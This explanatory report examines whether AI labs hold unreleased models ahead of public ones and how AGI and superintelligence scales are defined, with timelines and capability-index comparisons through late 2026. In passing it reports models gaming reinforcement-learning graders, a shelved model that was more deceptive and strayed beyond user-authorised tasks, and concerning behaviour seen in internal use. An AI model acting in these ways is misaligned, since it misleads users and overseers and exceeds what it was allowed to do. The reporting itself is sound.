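# Do AI labs have unreleased systems far ahead of public ones, and could superintelligence arrive around 2028?

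## What an unreleased AI model is and why release lags behind training

AI companies train and test their models, and often use them internally, before anyone outside the company can use them. The strongest AI system in existence is therefore almost always one the public cannot use. The leading companies, called frontier labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose research arm is Google DeepMind.

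It is ordinary for labs to have unreleased models, but two questions remain open. The first is how strong those models are. They might be a few months ahead of the public ones, or they might already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The second is whether superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, could arrive by about 2028. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. A lab could have a model a year ahead of any public one and still be far from superintelligence, and superintelligence could arrive in 2028 even if every lab released each model the week it was ready. The questions are still related, because labs use their newest models to do AI research, so an unreleased model can speed up work on its successor before outsiders have seen either.

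### From training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes in unusual detail how the model moved through these stages. The report, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests in more than 200 pages, is the running example here.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next fragment of each passage. After every batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text written by other models, and filtered out duplicates. A large run takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Adding chips shortens the run only up to a point, because each adjustment starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Companies sometimes talk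 about a model at this stage. Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Google first mentioned Gemini 4 in public in the summer of 2026, while the model was still in pretraining.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text and not much else. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and can carry out long tasks. Much of this work is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt (for instance by checking whether its code passes tests), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Reinforcement learning is slow because an attempt at a long task may run for hours before it can be scored, and because staff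 have to build the tasks and repair them when a model finds a way to get the score without doing the work.

Training produces many versions of a model. Anthropic saves "snapshots" during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. So an employee describing an early snapshot and a company describing the final one may give different accounts of "the model" and both be telling the truth.

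Internal use usually starts before training ends. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6, which preceded Mythos Preview: the company gave staff several snapshots late in training, and a growing number of them used the model. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to add a 24-hour alignment review before it opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A day of staged tests cannot replace weeks of real work, which is one legitimate reason for a company to keep a model internal for a while.

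Labs run formal safety tests at the same time. Some are automated and fast, but others need people, either experts who try to get dangerous help from the model or trial participants whose performance on a laboratory task is measured with and without its assistance. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for risks involving cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

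The lab may then choose to give only limited access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally and would offer it to a small number of partners, mostly maintainers of important software, for defensive security work only. The company said its own safety policy had not required this. OpenAI took a similar but milder approach in September. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model to customers in its Daybreak programme before opening it more widely.

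General release has to wait for safeguards, which take time to build. Anthropic had said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse, and it launched Claude Fable 5 on those terms in June 2026. The current version, Claude Fable 5.2, includes filters that catch many questions about biology and cybersecurity and pass them to a weaker model.

A lab earns nothing from a model it does not sell, but it may also have a financial reason to withhold one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that a model able to do the work of AI researchers might be worth more to its owner as a private workforce than as a product. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) similarly questioned why a lab would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research. This argument predicts that delays will lengthen as models get better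 at research. It does not show that any particular delay has this cause, since a model may also be late because it is disappointing. In September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive had promised for June, had still not been released. Industry insiders took this as a sign that Google was struggling to keep up, and nobody quoted in the article suspected that it was hiding a breakthrough.

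### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

"The lab has something it hasn't released" can describe at least four situations.

While a model is in training, its weights are still changing, and even its developer can only estimate how good the finished model will be. Gemini 4 was in training in the summer of 2026.

An unreleased model is a trained model that the public cannot use, whether or not its developer uses it. It could be a secret breakthrough or a failed experiment that nobody has opened for months. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model that hasn't appeared is unreleased or unfinished. Gemini 3.5 Pro, for example, could have been either in September.

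Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. It can happen at any stage. The Opus 4.6 snapshots were in internal use while training continued, and labs keep using their models internally after releasing them publicly.

Finally, a model may be open only to selected customers. It counts as unreleased because the public cannot use it, but it is not really hidden. Mythos Preview was unreleased in April 2026, yet it was one of the most thoroughly described models in existence. Restricted access also does not always mean a stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of a single model. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards, and Mythos, for approved users, has a different set. On one test of scientific work, the newer Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Approved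 users benefit mainly in the fields where filters restrict Fable.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about what should count as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it by who has access, counting a system as internally deployed when its developer makes it available "exclusively for the developing organization". Meta uses nearly the same definition in its safety framework.

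*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", which shape its AI research, development or core infrastructure. These tasks include AI research itself, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that all of this runs on. A model can fit this definition even if outsiders can also use it. The paper reserves the term "unreleased models" for systems available only, or almost only, to the developer.

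Mythos Preview met both definitions from 24 February until early April, when it was in wide use at Anthropic but not yet open to partners. Once partners had access, it failed the exclusivity test, although nothing about its use inside Anthropic needed to change. Under the definition of Charnock and colleagues, it remained internally deployed for as long as Anthropic's researchers used it to build AI. Conversely, a model that a lab kept to itself and used only in its legal or personnel department would pass the exclusivity test but fail the test of privileged tasks, though Charnock and colleagues think such a case unlikely.

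Each definition suits a different half of the question. Exclusive access matters for judging how far the best hidden model is ahead of public ones. But a public model that writes a lab's training code counts as much as a secret one for judging whether AI is speeding up AI research, and so bringing superintelligence nearer.

### Ways of measuring a model

To say that one model is "ahead" of another takes some kind of ruler, and four are in common use.

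A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 scientific research tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer, and the model's score is the share it completes correctly. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

A capability index combines several benchmarks into one number. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, released the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on it. The same model had scored 53 on version 4.3. Its score rose because the company had changed the tests, so only scores from the same version are comparable.

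The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gets round part of this difficulty. It estimates an ability C for each model, and for each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, so that the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. The method estimates all these numbers together, so it can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models connect those benchmarks. Anthropic computes its own version of the index from internal results, and a day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, it revised the wording to distinguish this version from Epoch's public one. An internal index can track a model before release, but outsiders can't verify the figures.

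A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates it by timing people on a set of mostly software tasks and running the model on the same tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025 and now several generations old, had a horizon of about two hours. The two hours refers to the person's working time, not the model's, and GPT-5 failed about half the tasks of that length. According to METR's researchers, whom Pistillo cites, time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

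Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per weight per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. Unlike the other three measures, compute describes what a lab puts into training rather than the result. It also gives a sense of how much money is involved. In August 2025, AI Frontiers already put the cost of the largest runs at close to $1 billion.

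### The strongest public models in December 2026

Judging whether labs have a hidden lead requires knowing how good the public models are. In early December 2026, the best ones came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Google then added Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 in a company table described on programmer Simon Willison's blog. The order at the top depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of economically valuable work but judged it poor at software engineering.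 These models are very capable but uneven. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and direct more than a thousand subordinate AI agents. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from paid freelance projects, it scores 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the previous version.

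## The scales that rank AI systems up to superintelligence

Benchmarks and indexes can show that one model is ahead of another, but not whether either is an AGI. That depends on how good a system has to be, at how many things, and compared with whom. Researchers and companies answer these questions differently, so the same model can be an AGI on one scale and fall well short on another.

### Google DeepMind's levels

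*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scale with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A chess program, for example, can have the highest performance level but almost no generality.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
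|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Services in which people do the work, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
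| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The game programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None; a system here would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

From level 2 up, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare a model's English writing with that of people fluent in English.

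In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at a few things, such as short essays and simple programming. At most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, the chatbots were only Emerging, so their overall rating was "Emerging AGI". The researchers matched most earlier ideas of AGI to the Competent AGI level.

Morris and colleagues rate a system by the tasks it can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. A model that only a lab's own staff have seen can therefore be an AGI on their scale. An AGI doesn't need a robot body, but it must be able to learn new skills and recognise when to ask for help. They rate autonomy separately, from "AI as a tool" to "AI as an agent", because the owner of a very capable system may still choose to keep a person in charge of each step.

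A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues declined to say what share counts as most, which is the scale's weak point. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are also better at some tasks than others.

DeepMind researchers have since revised the scheme, renaming level 4 in a 2025 version of the paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure that progress. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. A model and a large sample of people take the same tests under the same conditions, and the resulting profile shows the percentage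 of people the model beats on each faculty. The paper doesn't attach level names to these profiles, but it identifies two thresholds, the median on all ten faculties and the 99th percentile on all ten. It treats a score below the median on even one faculty as a significant weakness.

Burnell and colleagues also changed the comparison group from skilled practitioners to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which is an easier standard for anything that takes training.

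The standard for superintelligence has become harder to meet. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats superintelligence as a range on a continuum. According to i-SCOOP, a site that summarised the report, it compares an ASI with whole collectives of human experts who can use only technology from 2010 or earlier. Without that limit, the experts could build an ASI and have it do the work, which would make the definition circular. The report places "Universal AI", a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run, above ASI.

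### Milestones from other groups

OpenAI has used several standards of its own. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In July 2024 the company gave its staff a five-stage scale. The stages are chatbots, which hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems about as well as a highly educated person; agents, which act on a user's behalf for days at a time; innovators, which help invent things; and organizations, which do the work of an entire company. The scale defines stages by kind of use and has no percentiles or test scores to mark where one ends.

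Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he summarized in 2024 as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each faster than a person.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a simpler scale from Legg, an author of all three DeepMind papers above. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including work such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. ASI goes beyond full AGI.

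The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, uses milestones that track the automation of AI development. An Automated Coder (AC) exists when a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, and ASI is far better than the best humans at nearly all of it.

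The table matches these milestones to the DeepMind levels. Morris and colleagues made the matches for the charter definition and an earlier version of Legg's. The other matches are approximate.

| Milestone | Nearest DeepMind level | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: chatbots | Emerging AGI | Close match |
| OpenAI: reasoners | None | High performance on one family of tasks |
| OpenAI: agents | None | Describes autonomy, which DeepMind rates separately |
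| OpenAI: innovators | None | A narrow system such as AlphaFold could qualify |
| OpenAI: organizations | None | Many copies of a Competent AGI might be enough |
| Minimal AGI | Competent AGI | Legg compares with typical people, DeepMind with skilled ones |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Exceptional AGI | Counts only work with economic value |
| Powerful AI | Exceptional AGI | Also requires speed and numbers, which no DeepMind level measures |
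| AC and SAR | None | Narrow: software engineering and AI research |
| TED-AI | Between Exceptional AGI and ASI | Matching the top experts is enough |
| ASI (AI Futures Project) | ASI | Requires a wide margin over the best humans; on the 2023 scale any margin will do |

AC and SAR don't correspond to any level of general ability. This matters for forecasts of superintelligence because a lab could automate its own research with a model that is poor at judging social situations or reading a floor plan. Such a model might not be a Competent AGI, but it could bring an ASI closer than a well-rounded AGI with no special skill at AI research would.

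### How the same model can have several levels

Researchers call an uneven set of abilities "jagged". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure the unevenness by converting each test result into a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's result, μ the human average and σ the standard deviation among people. They cap z at 3 in either direction so that one enormous strength can't swamp the rest. Their example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On a mathematics competition it scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives z = 1.99. On visual puzzles it got 41% against a human average of 64.2%, and z was −1.02. So the model was in roughly the top 3% of people at one task and the bottom 16% at the other. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, comfortably above the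 human average, and anyone who saw only the mean would have no idea that the model was bad at visual puzzles. (The mean also mixes two comparison groups, since the people who took the mathematics test were far better at mathematics than ordinary adults.)

GPT-6 Astra's best results were higher. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use. We can't convert these percentages directly into levels on the DeepMind scale, because we can't tell from a score of 72.6% how many skilled adults would do worse.

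Suppose a model with similar strengths and weaknesses beats everyone at proving theorems. Compared with skilled adults, it is at the 99th percentile in programming and factual knowledge, the 95th in data analysis, the 92nd in essay writing and the 91st in interpreting images. It is at the 70th percentile in operating unfamiliar software, the 55th in judging social situations, the 30th in keeping a week-long project on track and the 10th in learning a new job over a month. Its level depends on how the tester combines these ten numbers.

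| Rule | Deciding number | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 74 | Competent |
| More than half of the abilities | 91 (sixth best) | Expert |
| Eight of the ten | 55 (eighth best) | Competent |
| Nine of the ten | 30 (ninth best) | Emerging |
| Weakest ability | 10 | Emerging |

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests from the psychology of human intelligence and averages the scores for ten equally weighted abilities, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system loses only ten points if it can't retain anything new. A model could score 90% and still forget each day's work overnight, which few employers would call general intelligence.

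Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten difficult and very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) places a system at a level only if its worst result in every family of tasks passes the threshold. To pass Legg's similarly strict test for Minimal AGI, a system must succeed at all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point.

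The weakest-ability rule seems right for judging whether a model could fully replace a person, since one missing ability can keep it from doing the job. The rule is too strict for judging how much a model could affect the world. A system that lost track of week-long tasks could still find dangerous software flaws or design a better training method.

The required success rate moves the level as well. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI, reports that the model could work independently for 12 hours if the standard was success half the time. At 80% success the figure was 70 minutes. If these are time horizons of the usual kind and success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, the two figures imply a chance of success of roughly

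p = 1 / (1 + (t / 12)^0.6)

for a task that takes a skilled person t hours. The model would finish an eight-hour task about 56% of the time. For 90% success the limit would be around 18 minutes, and for 99% about 20 seconds. The last number is an extrapolation far beyond the data and is probably too pessimistic, because faulty test questions produce some failures whatever the model does. Skilled people don't finish 99% of day-long tasks either.

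Suppose the imaginary model has this curve, and its test of unfamiliar software consists of day-long tasks. It passes if the tester requires a 50% success rate and fails if the tester requires 80%. Under the eight-of-ten rule, failing that one test moves it from Competent to Emerging, even though the model hasn't changed.

### The AGI claim for GPT-6 Astra

The ambiguity made the news on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing with the words quoted in the headline. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. The company itself claimed only that Astra "meaningfully approximates" AGI, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry,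 2026).

According to Fortune, Brockman pointed to Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does, which he thought could mark the start of the era. But he did not offer a threshold. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Next Web (2026) gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. This definition drops the charter's references to autonomy and to most economically valuable work.

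The term AGI used to have legal force. Huxiu recounts that under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger based on profits of around $100 billion. From October 2025 an independent panel had to confirm any declaration, and in April 2026 the companies replaced these conditions with fixed dates. By September, Brockman could announce an AGI era without affecting the contract, so the announcement had much smaller consequences for OpenAI than it would have had a year earlier, though this doesn't show that he was insincere.

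Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and found that nobody had tested Astra on several abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. OpenAI's leaders disagreed too. According to Huxiu, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said around the same time that the company was not quite at AGI, and Mark Chen, its research chief, put it 80% of the way there.

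Some researchers who helped to popularise the term "AGI" were unconvinced for other reasons. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power. Bach's objection is about how a model gets its abilities, so it doesn't affect a system's rating on the DeepMind scale, which measures only what a system can do. Goertzel's objection matters more for the upper levels than the lower ones, because a system that could do everything a capable person can, only faster, would easily qualify as a Competent AGI.

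Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that generality and level of intelligence are separate, and that AI became general when language models began handling tasks nobody had trained them for. By that standard, AGI arrived by 2023, and Astra is just a more capable example. Morris and colleagues had already answered this argument by classifying such models as Emerging AGI. In their view, a model that can attempt anything but often gets it wrong isn't yet general in a useful sense.

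Astra may well have been a Competent AGI under a lenient reading of "most tasks", but nobody has compared it with skilled adults on a broad enough set of tasks to know. AI looks further from meeting the charter's definition, which requires it to outperform people at most valuable work. Even Claude Fable 5.2 scores below 50% on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### What "a higher level" would have to mean

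A rumour about a hidden model is harder to assess than Brockman's claim, which was hard to assess even though anyone with a subscription could soon try the model. Saying that a lab has something "a level above" the public models means very little unless the speaker names a scale and a level, the people used for comparison, the share of abilities that must reach the standard, and the success rate.

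The speaker also has to say which system they mean. AGI Society points out that an internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, while Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Crediting Astra with producing the proof would treat two systems as one.

Test conditions matter nearly as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested Astra on it in two ways. Astra scored 62.7% with standard software connecting it to the games, and 99.9%, the figure OpenAI announced, with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. If a lab tests its hidden model with the second kind of software and outsiders test a public model with the first, the hidden model will look far stronger even if the two are identical. Definitions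 can also leave conditions unstated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues for not specifying whether a model only has to perform well when prompted or must also act on its own initiative.

Even with all of this fixed, a system can be a level higher without being far ahead. Under the nine-of-ten rule, the imaginary model rises from Emerging to Competent if its handling of week-long projects improves from the 30th to the 50th percentile, which might take only a few months of ordinary progress. Another model could improve at mathematics and programming for a year and stay at the same level. The claim that a hidden system is a level higher and the claim that it is years ahead therefore each need their own evidence.

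A testable version of the claim might be that, on a given date, a named lab had a trained, unreleased model that beat the median adult on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, and no public model did so with the same tools and computing budget. A score below the median on any one faculty would refute it. Burnell and colleagues want the test questions kept private, so that no model can have seen the answers in training, and they want an independent party to audit the questions and the results.

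At present, even the lab would struggle to establish this. Burnell and colleagues reviewed the available tests in March 2026 and found large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Huxiu reports that DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Labs can more easily publish a striking result in a single field, as they did with the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, and this can establish that a hidden model is superhuman at one thing. But in the ten-ability example, going from the 99th percentile in theorem proving to better than everyone alive raises the average by a tenth of a point.

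## How far unreleased models have been ahead of public ones

AI companies rarely announce when a model finished training, but enough dates have come out since 2022 to show roughly how long they hold models back. A six-month delay doesn't necessarily mean a six-month lead, because a rival may release an equally good model three months into it.

### How long known models waited

| Model | Trained, or first in internal use | Public release | Delay |
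|---|---|---|---|
| "Unreleased 2022" (Anthropic) | 2022 | None | About four years so far |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 months |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | By July 2025 | Still months away in late August 2025 | Several months at least |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, when a model of the same class came out | 3.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | "Long" before September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Unknown |
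| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By late September 2026 | Shelved | No release |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | None by 5 November | More than 3 months by then |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | August–September 2026 | None by 5 November | 1 to 3 months by then |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | September–October 2026 | None by 5 November | Up to 2 months by then |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. ChatGPT launched that November on the weaker GPT-3.5, while OpenAI was still testing and adjusting GPT-4. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

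The olympiad model had a narrower advantage. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, enough for a gold medal. AI Frontiers pointed out the following month that OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 while holding back a model that was better at mathematics. That advantage lasted about four months, until the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. DeepSeek's model reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems.

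Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April 2026, and METR had tested it in March. Ordinary users had to wait until 9 June for Claude Fable 5, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts code written per person, and Mythos Preview is the only model on the chart with separate marks for internal access and release.

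For GPT-6 Astra, the only evidence is Sam Altman's word. Within days of the September launch, 梦晨 (2026) reported in *奥特曼：GPT-6早训练完了，更更更强的模型很快发布*, an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, that Altman said Astra had finished training long before. Altman also said that "much, much, much more capable" models would come out soon, and that a training run OpenAI had recently paused over safety concerns was for a future model. He gave no dates or scores, and as head of the company he has obvious reasons to promote its next product.

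OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. That is a solid gain for eleven weeks, though perhaps smaller than Altman's description suggested, and he may have had a different model in mind.

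A shelved model isn't necessarily stronger than the public ones, and a higher version number is only weak evidence that it is. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released, scored 55 when Artificial Analysis tested it in October, two points below the older GPT-6 Astra.

The best evidence about current unreleased models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks with access to internal data. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, describes an appendix with four unreleased models. One dates from 2022 and would be far behind current models; some models stay unreleased because there is no reason to release them. The other three finished training between July and October 2026.

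Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to 新智元, the removed material includes a table of predicted scores for the models Anthropic expected to have over the following months. Model 4 was the strongest finished model in the appendix, but Anthropic already had some idea of how good its successors would be.

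### How large the leads were

新智元 reports that Model 4, Anthropic's best unreleased model in the comparison, scored 178.6 on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That was 4.1 points ahead of the best public model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 174.5 and was introduced on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5.

A similar figure is available for April. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend line. Opus 4.7, which went on sale nine days after the Mythos announcement, was about 1.0 point above the same line. The line itself rises by about 0.3 points in nine days, so the restricted model was roughly

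5.8 − 1.0 − 0.3 = 4.5 points

ahead of the new public one. Anthropic's lead over its own products was therefore about the same size in April and October, 4.5 points and 4.1 points. The two figures may not be perfectly comparable, because Anthropic can add or replace benchmarks between model releases, but they give no hint of a rapidly widening gap.

These numbers compare Anthropic's unreleased models only with its own public ones. The lead over the best public model from any company was sometimes much smaller. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it had restricted because of its hacking abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's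 network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, GPT-5.5 was only slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's lead in hacking had almost vanished two months after its staff first got access to Mythos Preview, and well before Fable 5 came out.

Sometimes the size of a lead becomes clear only afterwards. On 27 October, the best public score on Artificial Analysis' new index was 58, for Claude Opus 5.5. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 was available and had scored 65. Safety testing alone takes weeks, so Anthropic almost certainly had Fable 5.2, or something close to it, on the day the index appeared. If so, the hidden lead that day was about seven points, nearly as much as the eight between Opus 5.5 and Google's highest entry, Gemini 4 Argon. Given the dates, Fable 5.2 could be one of METR's numbered models. If it was Model 4, its release ended the 4.1-point lead on AECI about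 ten days after METR described it.

All the scores are rough. METR found that three of the fifteen benchmarks used to score Model 4 contained faulty questions or a few extremely hard ones, and leaving those three out raised the model's score by 1.1 points, to 179.7. That increase is more than a quarter of the measured lead, although a fair comparison would require rescoring Opus 5.5 the same way. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's public index is larger, with GPT-5.5 at 158.2 and a range from 155.4 to 165.8. Errors cancel out in a comparison if they affect every model equally, but not all errors do.

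In Epoch AI's data, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about the same. Anthropic's internal index has a slightly different scale, but a lead of 4 or 5 points on it looks like roughly half the gap between the best open and closed models.

### What a month of lead is worth

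Months and points don't convert at a fixed rate, because the pace of progress changes. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, by about 29 points a year instead of 15. If a company on that trend keeps each model back for d months, its lead over its own public models should be about

lead in points = 29 × d / 12.

To express the same lead in months of earlier progress, multiply d by 1.9.

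| Months ahead at the 2026 pace | Points ahead | Months of progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (Model 4 over Opus 5.5) | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 3.5 (the Mythos delay) | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| 7 (the GPT-4 delay) | 16.9 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 29 | 22.8 |

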